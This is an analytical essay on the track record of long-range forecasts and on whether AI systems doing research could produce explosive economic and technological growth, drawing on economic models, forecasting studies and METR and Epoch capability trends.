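Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Research effort would have to rise 14-fold over fifty years and about 200-fold over a century. If one worker in a thousand did research today and the workforce stayed the same size, one in five would have to do it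 in a century.

These figures also affect how we should read the price records, because Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts mostly cover decades in which research effort was growing quickly. The hindcasts are therefore evidence about what happens when effort keeps growing. If it stopped growing, the trends might flatten. They would probably flatten more slowly than the 13-year figure suggests, because if ideas get harder to find as we use up the easy ones, slower progress would also use them up more slowly. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that automating intelligence could quite possibly speed growth up instead.

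Some economists object to treating exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* responds to an estimate that the number of researchers had risen 25-fold. It points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as many components as the first, with only 25 times as many researchers. By that measure, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

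Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The percentage version is the right one for predicting whether Moore's law will continue, because the law describes percentage growth. But the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" suggests that researchers are achieving less, which doesn't follow if there was never any reason to expect the same effort to produce constant percentage growth.

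Additive growth also leaves part of the puzzle unexplained. American productivity has risen by about the same amount each year while measured research effort has grown, so each researcher seems to add less even in absolute terms. But research effort is poorly measured. Callum Jones and colleagues note that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovation, and that data from before the Second World War are usually missing.

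### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

Another way to measure research output is by how later researchers use it. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the earlier work it had built on, as though it had made that work unnecessary.

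Park and his colleagues' index of disruptiveness runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper or its references. If 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the paper scores (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell somewhat less between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed fairly constant, so the averages fell mostly because the amount of other work grew.

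A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because no later paper can be counted as citing both it and its references. In a 2024 paper, Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that many of these papers did have references, which the database had failed to record, and that such gaps were more common in earlier years. When they accounted for the missing references, most of the decline disappeared. Park and his colleagues replied that a decline remains when they exclude papers with no recorded references.

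The dispute makes citation data weak support for a slowdown. Even an undisputed fall would have been hard to interpret, because reference lists have grown longer. Someone who cites a paper is therefore more likely to also cite one of its sources. Bloom and colleagues' evidence is better for forecasting because it compares research effort with results people care about, such as denser chips.

### Why 2% growth cannot last

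Hanson and Karnofsky both argue that growth near the present rate must eventually end. In his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculated that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. After 10,000 years the multiple would be about 10⁸⁶. Spreading to other galaxies wouldn't solve the problem, because even at the speed of light humanity couldn't reach them fast enough to keep up with exponential growth.

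One reply is that value can grow without using more atoms, since a better song needs no more material than a worse one. Growth could therefore continue long after the use of energy and materials levels off, but it is hard to believe that better designs could get more value from every atom than everyone on Earth now gets from everything. A more technical reply is that GDP is an index built by comparing each year with the one before. If people in every generation valued each year's new products 2% more than the previous year's, the index could keep rising without anyone being 10⁷⁰ times better off. The argument is therefore stronger as a limit on physical production than as a limit on measured GDP.

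Counting atoms also gives little help in predicting when growth must slow. Two centuries of 2% growth would make the economy about 52 times as large, and five centuries about 20,000 times, but the number of atoms doesn't rule out either increase. The present rate could last past 2200 and still be a brief phase in a history of many thousands of years. Karnofsky uses this point to argue that our time is unusual.

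The phase could end in a further acceleration that reaches physical limits sooner, in a collapse, or in a gradual slowdown. Additive growth would be an especially gentle slowdown. If productivity now grows by 1% a year and keeps adding the same amount each year, then after 10,000 years it would be only about 100 times its present level and growing by about 0.01% a year.

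## How accurate long-range forecasts by people have been

Most long-range forecasts come from people's judgement rather than from curves fitted to data. An engineer or a novelist, for example, thinks about what seems possible and describes what the world will have in thirty years. Researchers have graded several large collections of such forecasts, and in most collections somewhat less than half of the forecasts came true. It is hard to say whether that is a good result.

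### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one. A score of 1 or 2 meant the prediction had come true and was remarkable (1) or good (2), 3 meant it had not come true yet but might, and 4 or 5 meant it was a mistake. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

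About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The best-rated included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The pass mark was strict. If seven judges thought an innovation had arrived and the eighth said "not yet", the forecast failed unless one of the seven had called the innovation remarkable.

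Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than this result justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. Even if they meant only that most items had a good chance, they should have expected at least 83 successes. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, and everything on the main list should have been likelier than that.

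Most of their errors were overestimates of change. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the existing pace of progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than occurred. He thought the Hudson Institute had done this. Electronics was the one area where such a forecaster would have expected too little change.

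Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

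### Three science-fiction writers

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted to test people who had not become famous for being right, so he commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb used only their non-fiction and found digital copies of about a third of it. The results below cover predictions at least thirty years ahead. The percentages exclude unclear cases, and the last column comes from subtracting the predictions about technology from the total.

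| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, all | Share right, technology | Share right, economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three did better at predicting what technology would be able to do than at predicting how it would affect the economy or culture. Wise had found the same difference in forecasts from 1890–1940.

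Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected huge fusion-powered factories to be extracting metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century.

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people already expected. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. He concludes that their record as a group was mediocre but not hopeless. He had a stake in the answer, because sceptics had used the supposed failures of past futurists against his argument that this could be the most important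 century. However, he published the full set of predictions so that readers could judge for themselves.

The percentages depend on how we count the unclear cases. If they all count as wrong, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, and if they all count as right, it rises to 56%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions with clear results were dated, difficult and about technology. Of these, 11 were right, but the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

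Another grader might also have scored the same predictions differently. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article. The model found ten of the predictions Arb had found and gave seven of them the same score. This rate of agreement is probably higher than it would be between two independent graders, because Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

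### The case against the futurists

The engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He assessed predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every forecaster he scored had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Many predictions by others on the list, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score.

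Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on the grader. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were off by only a year or two, for a success rate of 86%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that the article cited and got 7%. Other graders assessed predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 and got results between these two. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, while false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Futurists who grade themselves tend to report high accuracy. Andy Hines, for example, reports about 67% for himself and his colleagues.

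Luu attributes Kurzweil's failures partly to careless use of trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up. Plotting life expectancy since 1950 would have shown roughly steady or slowing growth, so the forecast failed because Kurzweil didn't check the trend.

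Luu thinks the good forecasters knew their subjects in detail and learned from their mistakes, while the bad ones applied a few big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but his evidence is weak. After everyone on his original list did badly, he chose the successful forecasters from memory, as he acknowledges. They include the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right half the time, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who was right every time, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

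### Why the scores are hard to interpret

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts for a large grant-making foundation and concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), that we can learn little from them. One problem, which Caplan's perfect record illustrates, is that a forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy questions. To judge a score, we need to know how well a simpler method would have done on the same questions, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight line drawn through past data. The old collections rarely allow this comparison. For example, Kahn and Wiener's 45 successes out of a hundred would be remarkable if informed people in 1967 would have given each innovation a 10% chance, but poor if they would have given each a 60% chance.

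Many forecasts are also too vague to grade. In 1964 someone predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the decade in which this came true could depend on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but graders found two sources for the true figure that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

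Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities, so it's hard to tell how well calibrated they were. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if she was 50% confident in each prediction, but badly overconfident if she was 90% confident. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were often overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. A reader could have got some value from Kahn and Wiener's list by ignoring how confident they were.

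Forecasters may not have tried very hard. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies seemed to have no plan for checking the results. When one group of forecasts does better than another, it is hard to know why, because nobody randomly assigned forecasters to methods.

Hit rates also ignore the size of an error. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A strict grader would mark the forecast wrong, but it was within 4% and would have been accurate enough for most planning.

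### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions, collecting probabilities and waiting for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated how likely countries were to openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, how likely borders were to change. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear weapons, and 34 took part in 1997.

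Tetlock and his colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They compared people's forecasts with two simple baselines. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every country the same probability of change, equal to the share of countries that did change. The second baseline had an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that share beforehand.

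The nuclear experts beat both baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Their average score across all horizons was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so their advantage did not come only from giving high probabilities more often.

Experts did no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes. Experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though both groups beat the second baseline. Errors grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that building a bomb usually takes a country years, and experts can observe the effort, while a secession or invasion may depend on a crisis that has not yet begun.

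The nuclear result is evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events. Five of the 42 questions at that horizon resolved as yes, and those five came from only three countries, because the researchers had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, and that the period turned out to be calm. On the other hand, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time. Averaging their forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

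### People compared with trend lines

If good historical data exist, a forecaster can extrapolate from them instead of asking experts. Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared the two approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). For six energy technologies, they collected experts' cost forecasts from earlier surveys and generated others by applying versions of Moore's law and Wright's law to the data available at the time. They then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

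The trend models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 90% ranges were much more likely to include it. The experts were overconfident, as Kahn and Wiener were, but they erred in the opposite direction because they expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. The models usually underestimated the decline too, but by less.

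Six technologies are a small sample, and trend models are best suited to quantities like cost. Way also belonged to the Oxford group that had developed some of the models, so this was not an independent test.

In 2012, Carie Mullins, an analyst at the Tauri Group, evaluated a large set of past technology forecasts for the American defence department. She found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported results from the same project. Of the nine forecast features tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would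 happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

They also reported that long-term forecasts had done worse than random guesses. That comparison requires knowing how often a random guess would have been right. Nobody knows what share of randomly chosen inventions would have arrived by a given year, and Muehlhauser did not find their estimate convincing.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) forecast events from a few years ahead to the end of the century. Its 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, graded the forecasts on the first questions to come due.

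Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved by mid-2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
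| Score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

A result with a 9% chance is not shocking by itself, but all four errors were in the same direction. However, the errors were not independent. Better language models raised all the scores, so someone who underestimated those models in 2022 was bound to do badly on every question.

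The experts did better than the superforecasters, just as the nuclear experts had done better than non-experts. General forecasting skill may be less useful when a field has just begun to change quickly, since in most fields it works well to assume that next year will look much like this one. These results show that people can badly misjudge even the near future of a fast-moving technology. But because the forecasts covered only about three years, they don't show that the same people's forecasts for 2050 or 2100 are also too cautious. Progress could speed up for three years and slow down later.

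### Too early, too late and too far ahead

People making long-range forecasts sometimes expect too much and sometimes too little, which makes their errors hard to correct for. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes technology forecasts as generally too optimistic but gives computers and wireless phones as exceptions, which surprised even some of the people developing them. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found errors in both directions within one industry. American factories adopted the integration technologies of the 1980s less than forecasters had expected, and the internet in the 1990s far more. Fye and colleagues found that when a predicted event did occur, forecasters were as likely to have predicted it too late as too early.

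So a planner cannot simply add ten years to every forecast date. The errors may follow some pattern by field, since forecasters in the 1960s expected too much of transport and too little of electronics, and experts later underestimated the fall in energy costs. But we know this only in hindsight, and in 1967 it would have been hard to say which field would be the exception. Albright recommends looking for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people experiment, which keeps the trend going.

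Forecasts of which technologies will arrive are more accurate than forecasts of when. This is partly a matter of logic, since anyone who correctly predicts that a device will appear by 2000 has also correctly predicted that it will appear. Some of the failed predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list could still come true, but a company that had invested in them in 1967 would have gone bankrupt long ago. For questions about humanity's long-run future, a forecast that gets the technology right but the date wrong by thirty years may still be valuable, unless the answer depends on the order in which technologies arrive.

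Nobody has a graded record of forecasts a century ahead. The best collections cover 10 to 50 years, and those covering longer periods mostly consist of undated remarks by writers. In 1997 Tetlock asked his 34 forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within a hundred years. The nuclear experts said 40% on average and the others 42%. These averages are so close that the outcome, due in 2097, will be almost no help in judging which group was better at forecasting. If there has been no such attack by then, the squared error will be 0.16 for a forecast of 40% and 0.18 for one of 42%.

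## Whether AI that does research would break the historical pattern

Human researchers produced nearly all the progress in the historical trends, and a society can't quickly get many more of them. Training one takes decades, and the supply ultimately depends on the size of the population. According to Davidson, economic growth stopped accelerating once extra output no longer led to more people and therefore more ideas. AI that could do research would restore the link between output and ideas, because a company could use its profits to buy chips and run more AI researchers.

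### When growth speeds up and when it fades

Economists often describe research with an idea production function, such as

growth rate of technology = a × Sᵖ ÷ Aᵈ.

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The exponent p allows for wasted effort, since people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If p is 0.75, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by only 68%. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

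As long as only people do research, S grows slowly whatever happens to A. But suppose AI systems do the research and are improving their own software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S doubles whenever A does. Growth then speeds up if p is greater than d, is exponential if they are equal, and fades if p is less than d.

For example, suppose p is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If research is then 1.6 times as hard, twice as many researchers will finish the next doubling in 80% of the time. If it is 2.5 times as hard, the next doubling will take 25% longer.

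| Doubling of efficiency | Research gets 1.6 times as hard each time | Research gets 2.5 times as hard each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 19 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 23 months |
| Fifth | 4.9 months | 29 months |
| First ten together | 4.5 years | 33 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The two cases differ little after two years, but the accelerating case reaches the thousandfold improvement almost 29 years before the other. Its growth is hyperbolic, and its curve reaches infinity after five years.

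For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that research gets about 8.6 times as hard whenever technology doubles, so doubling research effort each time would not be nearly enough to keep technology improving at the same rate. But AI that could do every job would let people reinvest output in workers and machines as well as research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when this would make growth accelerate. If the economy doubles all its inputs, including research, technology eventually improves by about 25%. Growth then accelerates if doubling the inputs would raise output by more than 60% without better technology, because 1.6 × 1.25 is 2. Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, which would be easily enough. A shortage of something that nobody can make more of, such as land, could push the figure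 below 60%.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress, at roughly the average rate of the past century, in less than a decade. To illustrate this speed, they imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

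Their calculation uses the idea production function, with p at 0.75 and d at 2.4. To make technology improve ten times as fast immediately, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold, because much of the extra work would be duplication. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas got harder to find. After a decade, research effort would be about 600 times its starting level.

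AI could supply that much if recent trends continued. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Over a decade, that is still a ten-million-fold increase, which the formula converts into more than 300 years of progress.

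The conservative scenario also leaves out any acceleration from AI improving its own software, though they think such acceleration is about as likely as not. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the accelerating case in the table, but it does require AI that can do almost all the thinking involved in research. The decade begins only when such AI exists, which they think is likely within twenty years.

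The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates. Economists estimated p and d from decades in which research effort grew by about 4% a year, and nobody knows whether the same values would apply after a ten-million-fold increase. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. With ten million times the effort, technology then improves about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear" under this formula.

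AI researchers have tended to expect a slower acceleration. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after human-level AI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. Both medians had stayed the same since 2016, although AI had improved greatly.

### Experiments, chips and jobs that AI can't do

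Research also needs equipment and time. A company can't find out in a week whether a drug is safe over five years, however much thinking it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that physical work and equipment make up 30% of research and don't grow. By their formula, the required increase in thinking rises from 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. They assume 10,000-fold to be cautious, which is still far less than ten-million-fold.

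But this formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula and 0 if the inputs can't replace each other at all. If the elasticity were one half, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold while the physical inputs stayed fixed. At 0.83, the limit would be about 410-fold, still short of the 600-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

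MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and direct people or robots to run more of them. They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This is a fair way to define a century of progress, but it makes the claim less informative. A decade of major advances in mathematics and no new drugs would count as a century of progress, even though someone waiting for a cure would hardly notice it.

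AI research requires experiments, which need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Almost all the rest went to experiments. If new ideas are useless until they have been tested on many chips, a laboratory with a million AI researchers might not progress much faster than one with a thousand. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for chips was inconclusive.

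Erdil and Besiroglu argue that world output could grow by more than 30% a year, even without faster technological progress, if AI workers were cheap. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. In their model, growth would then pass 30% if people saved at least a fifth of their income. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth probably falls short. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

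Humans might still do some tasks, either because AI can't do them or because customers prefer a person. The table shows how much output would grow if AI made everything else almost free, depending on how easily people could replace those tasks with other things.

| Share of tasks left to humans | Fairly easy to replace (elasticity 0.71) | Hard to replace (elasticity 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
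| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold |

These figures are too high for any real economy, because AI work would not be free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers. The table is more useful for showing that bottlenecks can severely limit growth and still allow an enormous increase.

The growth rate then depends heavily on how quickly people adopt the technology. An eightfold increase in output means growth of more than 30% a year if it takes less than eight years, but only about 7% a year if it takes thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that slow automation could still end in very fast growth. Suppose AI takes over another 1% of all tasks each year, and the elasticity is one half. Output rises by about 2% in the first year, by 23% in the year the human share falls from 10% to 9%, and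 by 56% in the year it falls from 5% to 4%, because each step automates a larger fraction of the tasks humans still do.

There is little sign of fast adoption so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

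Governments might also slow adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they could do so for decades, because a country that adopted AI while others held back would gain so much. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers took them abroad anyway and the government gave up.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. That doesn't make explosive growth likely, because a single obstacle could be enough to prevent it. If there were five independent obstacles, each with a 15% chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one did would be 56%. The obstacles are not independent, since AI good enough to get round one might get round the others too, and this lowers the chance that at least one holds. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive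 growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. I think this is a reasonable summary of the arguments, but it is a judgement rather than the output of a model.

Economists' forecasts differ even more than this, largely because they make different assumptions about how much AI will improve. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) compares several. Daron Acemoglu forecasts a gain of 0.06% a year, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast about 1%, but both forecasts effectively assume that AI won't get any better. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh allow for much stronger AI and forecast that output will triple in 15 years, or grow about 7.6% a year.

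### How steady AI progress has been

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. METR originally found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the results, reports that METR also noticed that progress might have sped up in 2024, but that only six data points supported this.

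METR (2026) then revised its set of tasks and found a faster trend, with the horizon doubling every 89 days on data since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks rather than new models, since the old tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days over the same period. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

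These choices greatly affect a two-year forecast. The table starts from a horizon of five hours, close to METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original estimate | 7 months | 11-fold | 54 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 48-fold | 240 hours |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 104-fold | 520 hours |
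| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 295-fold | 1,470 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest forecast is less than a week and a half of work and the highest is about nine months. A forecaster could defend either. The longer record is less affected by chance, but it will mislead us if the rate really changed in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the change may be temporary. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that share can't keep growing once it is large. The post therefore predicts slower progress again in 2026 or 2027.

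METR may not be able to settle the question with its present tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A test made of such tasks can't distinguish a model with a two-week horizon from one with a two-month horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new results, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. By spring 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The series could therefore no longer track the models with the longest horizons, at the time when people most wanted to know whether progress was accelerating.

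The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many different tests into one score, so it is less affected when models near the maximum score on any one test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a gain of about 16 points over the next two years instead of 30. The pace has been steady since then. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

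The index's growth rate changed once, then held steady for more than two years. If AI had doubled the overall pace of AI research during those years, we would expect the index to have risen faster, unless research had become harder at the same time. But steady growth in the index doesn't mean steady growth in usefulness, because ten points need not be worth the same to a user at every level of the index.

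### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The change of rate in 2024 is not by itself evidence of feedback, since companies were also hiring more people and buying more chips. A lack of visible acceleration is also weak evidence against feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. In the accelerating case in the first table, the second doubling took only 2.4 months less than the first, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. The paper also shows that companies that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even if no single company is.

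AI companies have reported more direct evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's Claude models now write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent. Anthropic also found that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

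These are large changes, but they mostly measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much faster they make discoveries. Writing eight times as much code may produce far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas. Estimates of productivity are lower and less certain. Anthropic's staff said in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. An influential METR study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI had made them slower, even though they believed it had made them faster.

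Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to increase research effort for AI progress to accelerate by itself, without more human researchers or chips. They started from estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on improving them had each tripled every year. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

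The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside the first version of its coding agent. If AI made no difference to researchers' productivity then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has added about 9%. For each point to have added 15%, AI would have to make researchers more than nine times as productive now.

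This is a useful rough guide, but small changes in the inputs could change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient each year. Using that instead of their figure of three would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain is twofold, each point has added only 4%.

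The 9% is also an average, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first eight points and to 4 times that original level over the next eight, each recent point added 13%. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

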